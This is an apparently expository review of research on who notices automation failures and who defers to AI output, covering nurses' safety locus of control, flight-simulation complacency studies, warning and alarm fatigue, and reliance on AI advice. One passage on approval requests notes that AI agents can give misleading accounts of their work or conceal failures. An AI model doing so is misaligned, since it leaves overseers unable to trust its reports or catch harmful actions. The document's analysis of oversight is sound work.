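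Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found that some safety climate scales also include items on fatalism, which is a control belief held by the worker rather than a feature of the organisation. A study that uses such a scale may attribute to climate an effect that is partly due to the belief. Items on how dangerous a job is cause a similar problem, because workers in dangerous jobs get hurt more often even where management takes safety seriously.

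### Control beliefs and safety climate among nurses

The third study in *Owning Workplace Safety* measured safety locus of control and safety climate in the same people. Tedone and colleagues invited 950 people through nursing organisations and social media, and 205 eligible nurses volunteered, all working full time in direct patient care in the United States. Of these, 168 completed the first survey. The researchers kept the 152 who passed checks for careless answers, and 128 of them completed a second survey four weeks later.

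The first survey contained the 14-item locus of control scale and six items on safety climate, such as whether workers and management cooperate to keep conditions safe. In the second, the nurses rated their own safety performance on eight items, some about using correct procedures and others about voluntary efforts such as helping colleagues in dangerous conditions. They also reported how many minor and major injuries they had suffered in the past two weeks.

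Nurses with a more internal safety locus of control reported better safety performance four weeks later, with a correlation of 0.23 (margin of error about 0.06 to 0.39). Perceived climate had a correlation of only 0.07 with performance, which could easily be chance. Climate alone explained about 1 percent of the variation in performance, and adding locus of control raised this to about 6 percent. Locus of control predicted performance better than climate did in this sample, contrary to the usual finding.

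For injuries the result was the reverse. Nurses who saw a better climate reported fewer injuries (-0.27), but an internal belief had only a weak correlation with injuries (-0.09), which was not statistically significant. The belief may still be related to injuries, because with 128 nurses the margin of error runs from about -0.26 to 0.08, which includes the observed average of -0.20 in the meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues. Chance could also easily explain why the belief correlated less strongly with injuries than with performance.

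The researchers then tested whether the benefit of a good climate depends on what a nurse believes about accidents. They found a statistically significant interaction (B = 0.17, p = 0.03), with the slope linking climate to performance rising by 0.17 for each extra point of internality. Among nurses one standard deviation above the average on internality, each extra point of climate was associated with 0.11 more points of safety performance. The figure was 0.04 for average nurses and -0.03 for those one standard deviation below average, and neither of these two slopes differed significantly from zero.

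Tedone and colleagues conclude that an employer's support for safety makes no material difference to the performance of nurses who do not think safety depends on their behaviour. This is sensible, since a nurse who regards needlestick injuries as bad luck has little reason to respond to better safety training. But a single interaction in 128 people is weak evidence. Its margin of error runs from 0.02 to 0.31, so the true effect could be close to zero.

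The climate scores also contain an apparent error. Tedone and colleagues report a mean of 4.01 and a standard deviation of 2.20 for answers on a scale from 1 to 5. If they averaged each nurse's six answers, a mean of 4.01 would allow a standard deviation of at most about 1.7. If they summed the answers, no nurse could score below 6, so the mean could not be 4.01. The regression coefficients are consistent with a standard deviation of 2.20, so this is probably more than a misprint. The interaction and the correlation of -0.27 between climate and injuries both depend on the climate scores, so another study needs to confirm these two results before anyone relies on them. The correlation of 0.23 between belief and performance does not depend on the climate scores.

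### How far to trust reports of safe behaviour

The nurses judged their own performance, and people who believe that care prevents accidents may also want to see themselves as careful, which could partly explain the correlation of 0.23. Tedone and colleagues reply that people are probably the best source of information about their own beliefs, and that research suggests this kind of bias is less of a concern in social science. They also recommend that future studies use supervisors' reports and compensation claims.

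Their first reply is convincing for the control belief but not for safety performance, because nurses cannot report skipping a step if they did not notice it. Their data provide some defence that they do not mention. If some nurses had given favourable answers to everything, those who rated their own performance highly should also have rated the hospital's climate highly, but they showed little tendency to do so. The four-week gap between the surveys also makes a passing mood an unlikely explanation. However, the wish to appear careful may last longer than four weeks, and it would affect answers about safe conduct more than answers about management.

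The meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues has the same weakness. Its studies of control beliefs included 551 steelworkers, 92 Swedish fishermen and 328 plastics workers, who all rated their own behaviour. The average correlation of 0.28 therefore probably overstates how well control beliefs predict the behaviour an observer would see, but estimating by how much would require more observational studies.

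Self-reports can understate a link with accidents rather than exaggerate it. For individual workers, perceived climate had a corrected correlation of -0.20 with accidents in medical and official records and -0.13 with accidents that workers reported themselves. For group averages, the correlations were -0.42 with recorded accidents and -0.21 with self-reported ones. These results concern climate and not control beliefs.

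### Why injuries are harder to predict

Injuries are rare, especially over two weeks. The nurses reported an average of 0.22 each, so at least 78 percent of them had none. Careful and careless nurses would therefore mostly have had the same score of zero. Tedone and colleagues give this as one reason they found no significant link.

Many injuries also go unreported. A 2009 review by the US Government Accountability Office, cited by Beus, Payne and colleagues, suggested that workers may fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, for example because they fear discipline or would lose a bonus. In the plant where half the workers have three times the risk of the others, a perfect measure of liability would correlate at 0.33 with a year's accidents. If two thirds of the accidents went unreported at random, its correlation with reported accidents would be only 0.20.

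Under-reporting may not be random, though. Some internal workers may blame themselves for an injury and hide it, which would make internal workers look safer than they are. Others may report an injury because they think doing so will prevent the next one, which would make the group look less safe. Tedone and colleagues mention that nurses may avoid reporting for fear of setting off an investigation. But they had no injury records to compare with the nurses' own counts, so their study cannot show whether internal nurses under-report more or less than others.

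Tedone and colleagues also argue that injuries depend on conditions nurses cannot change, such as heavy workloads, missing equipment and poor management support. A nurse who firmly believes in safe lifting may still hurt their back if the ward has no hoist and nobody is free to help. The researchers therefore suspect that the belief may matter more in jobs with greater autonomy. This is reasonable but untested, because they did not measure autonomy.

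Finally, an accident may change what a person believes. A worker who follows every rule and still gets hurt has good reason to decide that accidents are partly luck. A worker who was careless may prefer to blame luck rather than themselves. Either way, a survey that asks about beliefs and past accidents at the same time would find that external workers have more accidents, even if their beliefs did not cause the accidents.

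Beus, Payne and colleagues separated studies that measured safety climate before injuries from those that measured it afterwards. For group averages, past injuries predicted later climate slightly better (-0.29) than climate predicted later injuries (-0.24), though the margins of error overlap widely. For individual workers' views, they found 32 samples in which the injuries came first and only one study in which they came later. The link between individuals' views of the climate and their injuries may therefore largely reflect how injured workers come to see their employer.

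In the nurses' study, the injuries counted in the second survey happened after the researchers had measured the belief, so they cannot have caused it. But earlier injuries may have. A nurse on a dangerous ward may have become fatalistic after several injuries and then suffered more because the ward was still dangerous. Tedone and colleagues recommend following people for longer, which would also capture more injuries. But Beus, Payne and colleagues compared studies of different lengths and found that climate predicted injuries less well over longer periods, perhaps because workplaces had changed. Beliefs could change too, so researchers would need to measure them repeatedly.

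Fogarty and Shardlow's study and the nurses' study both measured beliefs before counting accidents or injuries. In the first, the correlation was about 0.2 for five scales together, after allowing for chance. In the second, it was -0.09 for safety locus of control alone. On this evidence, an employer who hires workers with a more internal locus of control can expect somewhat better self-reported safety behaviour, but cannot count on fewer injuries.

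## Who notices failures and heeds warnings

In experiments on automated control, researchers make the system fail at chosen moments and record whether the person in charge notices in time, which injury records do not show. Someone may be good at spotting failures that come without an alarm but bad at responding to warnings.

### Failures that no alarm announces

*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes an airliner crash that killed 154 people just after takeoff from Detroit in August 1987. The crew had not extended the wing flaps and slats. They had also skipped the checklist that would have revealed this, and the system that should have warned them was not working. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little and so missing its failures or noticing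 them late.

Many experiments on complacency use a computer simulation of flight-deck work with three simultaneous tasks. Participants use a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on a cross, and they switch pumps on and off to hold two draining fuel tanks near 2,500 gallons. Automation does the third task: it monitors four engine gauges and corrects any pointer that moves away from its normal position.

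Sixteen malfunctions occur every ten minutes. When the automation catches one, a red light stays on until the fault is corrected. When it misses one, the gauge's pointer shifts but the green "OK" light stays on, and the participant has ten seconds to press the key for that gauge before the program resets it and counts a miss. A hiring manager is in a similar position when the AI gives a suitable applicant a low score and the warning tool shows nothing.

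Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people four half-hour sessions with this simulation. The automation caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, either 56 or 87.5 percent, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation caught far fewer of its failures than those with variable automation. But participants caught failures very efficiently when the gauges were their only job, however reliable the automation was.

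Participants did worse when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, even if the constant level was low. At that level it missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, compared with an average of four or five in the variable condition, so participants had more reminders that it could fail. The level of reliability also matters. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, although still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

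A later experiment that Prinzel reviews found that moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not help. The problem seems to be where people direct their attention. In eye-tracking studies, operators who missed failures had looked less at the automated part of the display. Real incidents show a similar pattern. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews an analysis of 143 aviation incidents, which found that people most often failed to monitor because other tasks distracted them.

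Looking away from a reliable gauge can be reasonable. If the automation catches 14 of 16 malfunctions and the fuel tanks need constant attention, a sensible operator will mostly watch the tanks. Some researchers therefore define complacency by comparing how often a person checks with how often they should, whether or not they miss a failure. A hiring manager with 60 applicants and a full calendar should replay some of the recordings but not all of them, and an employer who has never worked out how many can't tell which managers are complacent.

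### Complacency potential, boredom and confidence

*Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh et al., 1993), the first trait study with the simulation, tested only 24people, none of them pilots. It measured complacency potential, extraversion and energetic arousal, which is how lively and alert a person feels at the time. Among participants with high complacency potential, those with higher scores caught fewer failures (correlation of -0.42). Extraversion made no difference. Participants who felt more energetic caught more failures at first when the automation was constant.

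If the high scorers were half the sample, the correlation of -0.42 comes from 12 people, and its margin of error runs from about -0.80 to 0.20. The result is compatible with a very strong link or with none. Each person's detection rate is also imprecise, because with the automation's reliability constant at 87.5 percent, an hour contains only 12 failures to catch. Someone who catches 70 percent in the long run would often score below 60 or above 80 percent in a given hour, and this variation weakens any correlation with a trait.

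In 2001 Prinzel and three colleagues tested 40 students in two 40-minute sessions. Gawron reports that students above the middle score on complacency potential did worse at catching failures than those below it. Complacency potential correlated at 0.60 with boredom proneness and at 0.71 with everyday cognitive failures, such as not noticing a road sign. Boredom proneness and cognitive failures correlated at 0.72. The three traits overlap so much that 40 students are too few to show which one matters.

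The students with high complacency potential also did worse at tracking, which they did by hand. They seem more likely to have been less engaged or more distractible in general than to have trusted the automation and turned their attention to their other tasks, because that should have improved their tracking. General inattention would also explain why they reported so many everyday lapses. Screening out such people might give an employer more attentive staff, but it would not identify a specific weakness in dealing with automation.

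In her master's thesis, *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, DeVries (2001) also concludes that personality influences who becomes complacent. She looked at the same three traits, and she and two members of her thesis committee were among Prinzel's co-authors in 2001. The two reports probably describe the same experiment, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

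The later experiment by Prinzel comes closest to testing a control belief, though it measured self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability) rather than locus of control. Thirty people, most of them student pilots or newly certified pilots, first did a half-hour test in which they watched for slightly longer lines on a screen. They also rated their confidence in doing such tasks, and Prinzel split them into a more confident half and a less confident half, which had performed equally well on the test. A week later, the participants returned for four half-hour sessions with the flight simulation.

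Prinzel scored participants' monitoring from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The confident group averaged 0.89 and the less confident group 0.74. If participants rarely pressed a key by mistake, these scores mean the confident group caught about 78 percent of failures and the other group about 48 percent. The less confident participants did poorly mainly when the automation was constant.

The difference is suspiciously large. Judging by the published statistics, the two groups' averages were nearly six standard deviations apart, so almost every confident participant would have beaten every less confident one. Questionnaires very rarely separate people so cleanly, and these two groups had just performed equally well on a similar task. The direction of the effect may well be right, but its size is too doubtful to rely on until another laboratory repeats the experiment.

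Confidence may also have made monitoring worse under heavy workload. Participants could hand the tracking task to the automation when the work became harder. Thirteen of the 15 less confident participants did so, and none of the confident ones did. Prinzel concludes that the less confident group therefore monitored better under heavy workload. Readers can't check this, because the published monitoring scores compare only constant and variable automation, not light and heavy workload. Still, it is plausible that people who insist on doing everything themselves have too little attention left for the gauges.

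The much larger study *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* asked 475 online workers to imagine being very busy, for example while riding in a self-driving car, and to estimate how often they would check the automation. Those whose scores on the Monitoring scale showed less inclination to monitor expected to check less often (correlation -0.42), as did those with high expectations of automation. The researchers recommend testing the scale against eye movements or delays in noticing failures.

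### The Big Five and monitoring

In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, a meta-analysis for the US Air Force, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) looked separately at performance with automation, performance on monitoring tasks, and multitasking. Many of the monitoring results come from vigilance tests, in which a person watches for rare signals and may not be supervising any automation.

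Conscientious people did somewhat better at monitoring (0.19), while neurotic people and extraverts did somewhat worse (-0.15 each). Agreeableness and openness had no significant link with monitoring.

Abilities predicted monitoring better than personality did. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.40 with fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and 0.31 with working memory. About 63 percent of people in the upper half on fluid intelligence would be in the upper half on monitoring, compared with about 56 percent of people in the upper half on conscientiousness. People who tackle the source of their stress also monitored better (0.34), and those who try to ignore it monitored worse (-0.33).

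The estimates for performance with automation are less certain because few studies measured the Big Five. Conscientiousness correlated with performance at 0.26, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.42. The margin for extraversion ran from -0.44 to 0.36, so extraversion could clearly hurt or help performance. Brady and colleagues add that many studies used very short personality questionnaires, which probably made the correlations too small.

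Conscientiousness, by contrast, correlated negatively with multitasking. The correlation was tiny (-0.07), but it was negative in every study in the analysis. Brady and colleagues also cite a 2017 study in which conscientious people relied less on automation under heavy workload, were less accurate and missed more tasks. People who want to check every detail themselves may do this well when the workload is light but fall behind when it is heavy. Prinzel's confident participants, who kept the tracking task for themselves, may have had the same difficulty.

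The meta-analysis also reports a positive correlation of 0.31 between boredom proneness and performance, which would mean that easily bored people do better with automation. Some of the scores were probably reversed, because Brady and colleagues explain the correlation by the difficulty of staying vigilant through long uneventful periods, which would make it negative. In the experiment with 40 students, those more prone to boredom tended to be in the group that missed more failures.

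Another experiment with more participants found no link between the Big Five and performance. For two hours, 131 psychology students supervised four simulated drones. The automation suggested how many diamonds were in a picture and whether to authorise a strike on vehicles it had marked as enemy tanks. The students confirmed or changed each suggestion. The suggestions were correct 60 percent of the time for one group and 87 percent for the other. Across the two tasks, the researchers compared the five traits with accuracy, reliance on the automation and the number of images left unprocessed, and found no more significant correlations than chance would produce.

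With 131 people, this experiment would very probably have detected a correlation of 0.3, but it had only about a 63 percent chance of detecting one of 0.2. Its results are therefore evidence against strong effects of personality, but not against the weak ones in the meta-analysis. More conscientious students did report less distress after the session (a correlation of -0.35), and more neurotic students reported more (0.29). Students who were more distressed also left more images unprocessed, but they rated their distress after the task, so falling behind may have caused the distress.

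The newest study links complacency to a different set of traits. *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency in human-machine collaborative systems* (Yuan, Han and Sun, 2025) tested 48 people on an open-source version of the flight simulation, combining a complacency questionnaire with measures of task performance and brain activity. People low in conscientiousness, low in agreeableness or high in openness were more likely to be complacent.

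| Trait | Brady and colleagues, monitoring tasks | Drone simulation, 131 students | Yuan and colleagues, 48 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Better monitoring (0.19) | No clear link | Less complacency |
| Neuroticism | Worse monitoring (-0.15) | No clear link | No significant difference |
| Extraversion | Worse monitoring (-0.15) | No clear link | No significant difference |
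| Agreeableness | Not significant | No clear link | Less complacency |
| Openness | Not significant | No clear link | More complacency |

The evidence is inconclusive, as the findings on agreeableness show. Brady and colleagues found that agreeable people trust automation more, which should make them check it less, but Yuan and colleagues found that agreeable people were less complacent. With 48 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so a small study can miss real effects and greatly overstate those it finds. If a study tests five traits and none of them matters, there is still about a 23 percent chance of at least one significant result.

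Only conscientiousness has a favourable result in both the meta-analysis and the newest experiment. Its effect on monitoring is small and may disappear or reverse when people are overloaded. None of these studies measured locus of control, so they do not show whether people who believe their own actions prevent harm are better at spotting failures that trigger no alarm.

### From an alert to an action

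People who receive a warning don't have to discover the problem themselves, but they still may not act on it. In the 1990s Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed a model of how people process warnings in stages. A person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to respond and then act, and a failure at any stage can stop the process.

Suppose the hiring manager's tool flags poor sound in an applicant's recording. The manager first has to notice the alert, which is unlikely if it is a small grey icon on a page they rarely open. They then have to understand that poor sound can garble the transcript and lower the score. Attention and working memory probably help with noticing the alert, and training with understanding it. Control beliefs have no obvious role in either, except that a manager who sees no point in checking may stop looking at the page.

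Next, the manager has to believe that the alert points to a real problem. Someone who thinks that scoring errors happen at random may doubt that a tool can predict them. Someone with a strongly internal locus of control might also dismiss the alert, because they think they would have spotted a garbled transcript themselves. This trait could therefore help or hinder, depending on whether it makes a person take the warning seriously or feel that they don't need it.

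Control beliefs should matter most for motivation, because replaying a recording takes time and a fatalistic manager has little reason to do it. But a motivated manager must also be able to act before the rejection letter goes out. If the company sends letters automatically at noon and the alert arrives at one o'clock, even a manager who firmly believes in careful review will be too late to stop the letter.

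If 90 percent of alerts get through each of the five stages, 59 percent lead to an action. A control belief that raised the figure for motivation from 90 to 95 percent would raise the total to 62 percent. If only half of the alerts got through the motivation stage and the other stages stayed at 90 percent, the total would be 33 percent, and raising the figure for motivation from 50 to 70 percent would bring it to 46 percent. A control belief can therefore make a difference where people see and understand warnings but doubt that responding is worthwhile, though it can do little where they never see the warnings.

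### False alarms and the decision to respond

How readily people respond to warnings also depends on how often the warnings are right. In signal detection theory, sensitivity is how well a person or tool tells real problems from harmless cases, and the response threshold is how much evidence triggers a response.

Singh et al. related complacency potential to the share of failures that participants caught. This measure doesn't count false alarms, so someone who pressed a key at the slightest movement of a pointer would score well without being any better at reading the gauges.

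Prinzel accounted for false alarms by averaging the share of failures that participants caught and the share of normal cases that they left alone. Even this average depends partly on a participant's threshold for intervening. A manager who overrides 80 percent of wrong scores and 20 percent of right ones gets 0.80 on this measure. A colleague who is equally able to tell wrong scores from right ones, but overrides 95 percent and about 48 percent, gets 0.73. Part of the gap between Prinzel's two groups may therefore reflect how readily they pressed the key rather than how well they could recognize a failure.

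The warning tool has a threshold too, and when real problems are rare, a cautious setting can flood the overseer with false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 transcripts are badly garbled. A cautious setting flags 90 percent of these and 10 percent of the sound ones. A strict setting flags 70 percent of the garbled transcripts and 2 percent of the sound ones, though the tool is equally able to tell them apart on either setting. Suppose also that the manager learns from experience to check alerts about as often as they turn out to be real.

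| | Cautious setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled transcripts flagged, out of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Sound transcripts flagged, out of 980 | 98 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 16% | 41% |
| Garbled transcripts the manager checks | About 3 | About 6 |

The strict setting misses more garbled transcripts, but the manager catches twice as many as with the cautious one because the alerts are more believable. The cautious setting is better only if the manager checks more than about a third of its alerts. At five minutes each, checking all 116 of the cautious setting's alerts would take nearly ten hours, compared with less than three hours for the strict setting's 34.

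On the cautious setting, a typical manager checks 16 percent of the alerts. A more diligent one might check 30 percent and catch about five garbled transcripts, still slightly fewer than a typical manager catches on the strict setting. An employer who sees staff ignoring alerts should therefore count how many of those alerts were real before blaming anyone's character. If five out of six were false, staff with other urgent work have some reason to ignore them.

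Traits could influence both sensitivity and threshold. An anxious person may respond to more alerts, both real and false. A person with a good working memory may be better at combining an alert with what they already know about the case, and so respond mainly to real alerts. Both would catch more real problems, but the anxious person would also waste more time on false alarms. A useful trait study therefore has to record responses to both real and false alerts.

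### Control beliefs on the road and alarms on the ward

Driving researchers have tried to link control beliefs with warnings and automation. In 2002 Rudin-Brown and Noy studied lane-departure warnings, which alert drivers who are drifting out of their lane. Two years later Rudin-Brown and Parker studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The researchers reasoned that drivers with an external locus of control would be more willing to leave the driving to a device, while those with an internal locus would stay more involved.

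In the cruise-control study, drivers followed another car on a test track. With the system on, they did better at a side task but reacted more slowly to the brake lights of the car ahead. Similarly, people in the flight simulation turn to their other tasks once automation takes over one of them. Such experiments can usually include only a small number of drivers, so they are poorly suited to measuring traits. With 20 drivers, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, more than twice the correlation between conscientiousness and monitoring in the Air Force meta-analysis.

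The driving studies also show why the type of device matters. A lane-departure warning leaves the steering to the driver and calls for a response only when something seems wrong. Adaptive cruise control does part of the driving and may give no signal when it handles a situation wrongly. An external driver might react promptly to the lane warning, because they are following an instruction, and still monitor the cruise control too little. Likewise, a hiring manager who obeys every alert about sound quality may never question a score that comes without an alert.

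A hospital bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level appears to cross a limit, but often the patient has only moved or a sensor has slipped. Nurses who hear many false alarms during a shift may respond slowly, turn down the volume or stop responding. This is known as alarm fatigue. A good night's sleep does not cure it, because the nurses have learned over years that most alarms need no action.

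Whether some nurses are more prone to alarm fatigue is hard to measure. Nurses with unstable patients hear more alarms, so a fair comparison requires nurses with similar patients and equipment. Questionnaires about how burdensome alarms feel may also mislead. A conscientious nurse who answers every alarm could find them more exhausting than one who ignores them, and so appear more fatigued while keeping patients safer. Response times and missed emergencies would be better measures.

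Here too, control beliefs could make nurses either more or less likely to respond to an alarm. A nurse who believes that a quick response prevents harm has a good reason to go to the bedside, but one who is confident in their own reading of the patient may decide that the alarm can wait. An internal safety locus of control had a correlation of 0.23 with nurses' own ratings of their safety performance, but those ratings did not record responses to alarms, so the correlation doesn't show which effect is more likely.

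### Approval requests and disclaimers from AI systems

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, often stop to ask the user to approve an action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue, in which users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention. This matters because the action might delete files, make private data public or spend money without authorisation.

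Approval requests can be even less informative than a badly tuned alarm. An agent may ask for permission whenever it reaches a certain kind of step, whether or not anything is wrong. Suppose it makes 200 requests a day and one in 500 is harmful. A user who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.8 percent of the time but will let through a harmful action about every two and a half days. Because almost every request is harmless, the user learns from experience that reading them is usually unnecessary.

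The conditions also resemble those that produced complacency in the 1993 experiment. Users supervise an agent while doing their own work, and if it performs consistently, little keeps them alert. Judging a request is also harder than reading a gauge, because the user may need to know what the agent is trying to achieve, what it has already done and what the proposed command will change. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents produce this information faster than people can properly review it.

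Agents can also give misleading accounts of what they have done or conceal failures. The user faces the same difficulty as a participant whose "OK" light stays green after a malfunction. Asking for approval more often will not help if the request hides the problem.

Experienced software developers take shortcuts under these conditions. In research that Mitchell and colleagues review, developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Both shortcuts save time and are often reasonable, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover the fault. Experts were particularly likely to over-rely on an agent when working slightly outside their expertise, for instance in a programming language new to them.

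Many chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Because the notice appears with right and wrong answers alike, it does not help users decide which answers to check. In signal detection terms, it has no sensitivity. It may remind a new user to be careful, but the user soon has no reason to look at it again. Other features of an answer can make users less careful. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy.

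Mitchell and colleagues' position paper argues from earlier research and users' own reports. It gives good reasons to expect approval fatigue but does not estimate how many harmful requests people let through. They attribute the problem to poor design and to limits of attention that affect people generally, and do not relate it to personality or control beliefs. It is therefore unknown whether conscientious people keep reading requests for longer, or whether people with an internal locus of control are more likely to refuse a dangerous one.

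Researchers could test this by mixing harmful requests with routine ones in a safe environment. They would measure participants' traits beforehand, then record which requests each person approved, how long they looked at each request and how many harmless ones they refused. The study would need about 190 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. It would also have to run long enough for participants to get bored, because almost anyone can read the first ten requests carefully.

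## Who defers to a wrong output

When an AI system makes a recommendation, the overseer has to accept or overrule it. This decision is easier to study than missed failures because every case produces a response that researchers can record. But some ways of counting deference do not show whether the person was right to defer.

### How researchers measure reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. They describe agreement as the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the AI's, and switching as the share in which a person changes their first answer after seeing the advice. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right. Researchers also report over-reliance, the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance, the share of right outputs that they reject.

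Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and each case has only two possible answers, so overruling a wrong output always gives the right one. One reviewer accepts every output. Another corrects 8 of the 10 wrong outputs but also overrules 12 right ones. A third overrules every fifth output without looking at it.

| Reviewer | Agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
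| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90 |
| Corrects 8 errors, overrules 12 right outputs | 80% | 20% | 13% | 86 |
| Overrules every fifth case blindly | 80% | 80% | 20% | 74 |

The second and third reviewers agree with the AI equally often, so an employer who tracked only agreement could not tell that one is good at spotting errors and the other cannot spot them. If the employer tracked only correct decisions, they would prefer the first reviewer, who adds nothing to the AI.

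Which reviewer does better depends on the AI's accuracy and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the second reviewer keeps correcting 80 percent of errors and overruling 13 percent of right outputs, they make more right decisions than the first once the AI is right in fewer than about 86 percent of cases. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, they would make about 85 right decisions in 100, compared with 80 for the reviewer who accepts everything. With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, they prevent eight errors and create 12, which is still worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than one and a half times as much harm as a needless override.

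Agreement can also be a coincidence. A hiring manager who had already decided to reject an applicant does not defer to the AI by agreeing with its low score. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice. Researchers can then count how often people switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. These measures show influence more clearly, but few overseers give their own answer before seeing the AI's. The hiring manager sees the score first, and may never form an independent opinion that the score could change.

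Most of what we know about reliance on AI comes from people who are not overseers. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. They also warn that people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them.

### Control beliefs and following advice

Researchers have seldom tested locus of control with AI advice. Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, had 171 adult volunteers play an online card game. In each of ten rounds, players saw four numbered cards and guessed whether a fifth, face-down card was higher or lower than the fourth. A control group of 58 played without help. The other 113 saw an arrow pointing to one of the two answers. The researchers told 57 of them that the suggestions came from earlier players and 56 that they came from an AI algorithm. Both the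 arrows and the feedback on whether a guess was correct were random.

Players whose questionnaire scores indicated a more internal locus of control followed fewer suggestions (correlation -0.17). After controlling for the Big Five personality traits, the coefficient was -0.20. The tendency appeared whether players thought the advice came from people or from AI.

Sharan and Romano call this result significant, but its p-value of 0.083 misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With 113 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about -0.34 to 0.02. They had also predicted the opposite result, with more trust among people who had a more internal locus of control. Even if the estimate is accurate, the effect is small. A player whose locus of control was one standard deviation more internal than average would follow about 0.25 fewer suggestions over ten rounds.

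Another problem with the measure is that a player who ignored the random arrows would still match about five of the ten by luck, and the average player matched 4.8. The scores also varied slightly less than they would by luck alone (a standard deviation of 1.36, compared with about 1.6). Most players may therefore have paid little attention to the arrows, in which case the matches were mainly coincidences, which no trait can predict.

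The comparison between AI and human advice has the same weakness. Players matched 5.0 of the arrows they attributed to AI and 4.6 of those they attributed to people, a difference significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Since 5.0 is what a player would match by ignoring the arrows, the result looks more like a slight avoidance of human advice than a willingness to follow AI. Players did rate the AI as more trustworthy, at 2.5 out of 5 compared with 2.2 for people.

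None of the Big Five traits significantly predicted how many suggestions players followed. Players higher in neuroticism trusted the suggestions less, but their choices did not clearly reflect this.

The card game also cannot show who over-relies, because it gave players no evidence for telling a good suggestion from a bad one. If the result nevertheless held in hiring, a manager one standard deviation more internal than average would reject about 2.7 more outputs per 100. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time and the manager were no better than anyone else at spotting errors, about 2.4 of those extra rejections would be of correct outputs. The manager's independence would improve decisions only if it led them to examine the evidence.

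### People who pass decisions to others

Some people prefer to leave decisions to others, a tendency psychologists call buckpassing and measure with items such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." This differs from an external locus of control, since a person may believe that a decision matters a great deal and want someone else to make it for that reason.

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked 810 online volunteers to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, volunteers could answer alone or click to see ChatGPT's verdict, then click again for an explanation. Six of the verdicts were right and four were wrong. The instructions warned that the AI might be mistaken and asked volunteers to imagine they were preparing a leaflet about children's health.

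Volunteers looked at the verdict for 30 percent of the statements on average. Those more than one standard deviation above the mean on buckpassing looked 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those more than one below it. After the researchers allowed for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, the link between buckpassing and looking was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). Buckpassing and two other decision styles together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who looked. Self-rated knowledge of nutrition made a larger difference. The odds of looking were about 80 percent higher for volunteers who rated their knowledge as average than for those who rated it above average.

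When the AI was wrong, volunteers who had looked at its verdict gave the right answer 23 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for those who had not. When the AI was right, the figures were 90 and 84 percent. Volunteers probably looked when they were unsure, so the verdicts did not cause all of the difference. Even if the verdicts had caused the whole 34-point gap when the AI was wrong, the additional looking among strong buckpassers would have lowered their accuracy on those statements by less than 3 percentage points.

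Strong buckpassers were right 68 percent of the time overall and weak ones 71 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Twenty percent of the strong buckpassers said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time, compared with 12 percent of the weak ones. Mei and colleagues showed that buckpassers consult AI somewhat more and report relying on it more, but they do not claim to have shown that buckpassers over-rely on it.

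An overseer usually sees the AI's output without asking for it, so willingness to click may matter less than what the overseer does after seeing it. The decision styles made a small difference to reading time. People who opened an explanation spent an average of 14 seconds on it. Those one standard deviation higher on buckpassing spent about 1.2 seconds less, and those one standard deviation higher on vigilance, a tendency to search thoroughly before deciding, spent about 1.2 seconds more. Longer reading could help a manager notice that an explanation refers to an answer the applicant never gave. But reading time is only a rough sign of scrutiny, since people also read slowly when a text confuses them.

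### Assistants that are always wrong

The food experiment measured deference to isolated verdicts. An overseer works with the same system for months and could learn from experience how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn this.

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each had two possible answers, and students in a trial run got only 47 percent right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The fifth conversation showed how much the chatbot's record affected its influence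 on participants.

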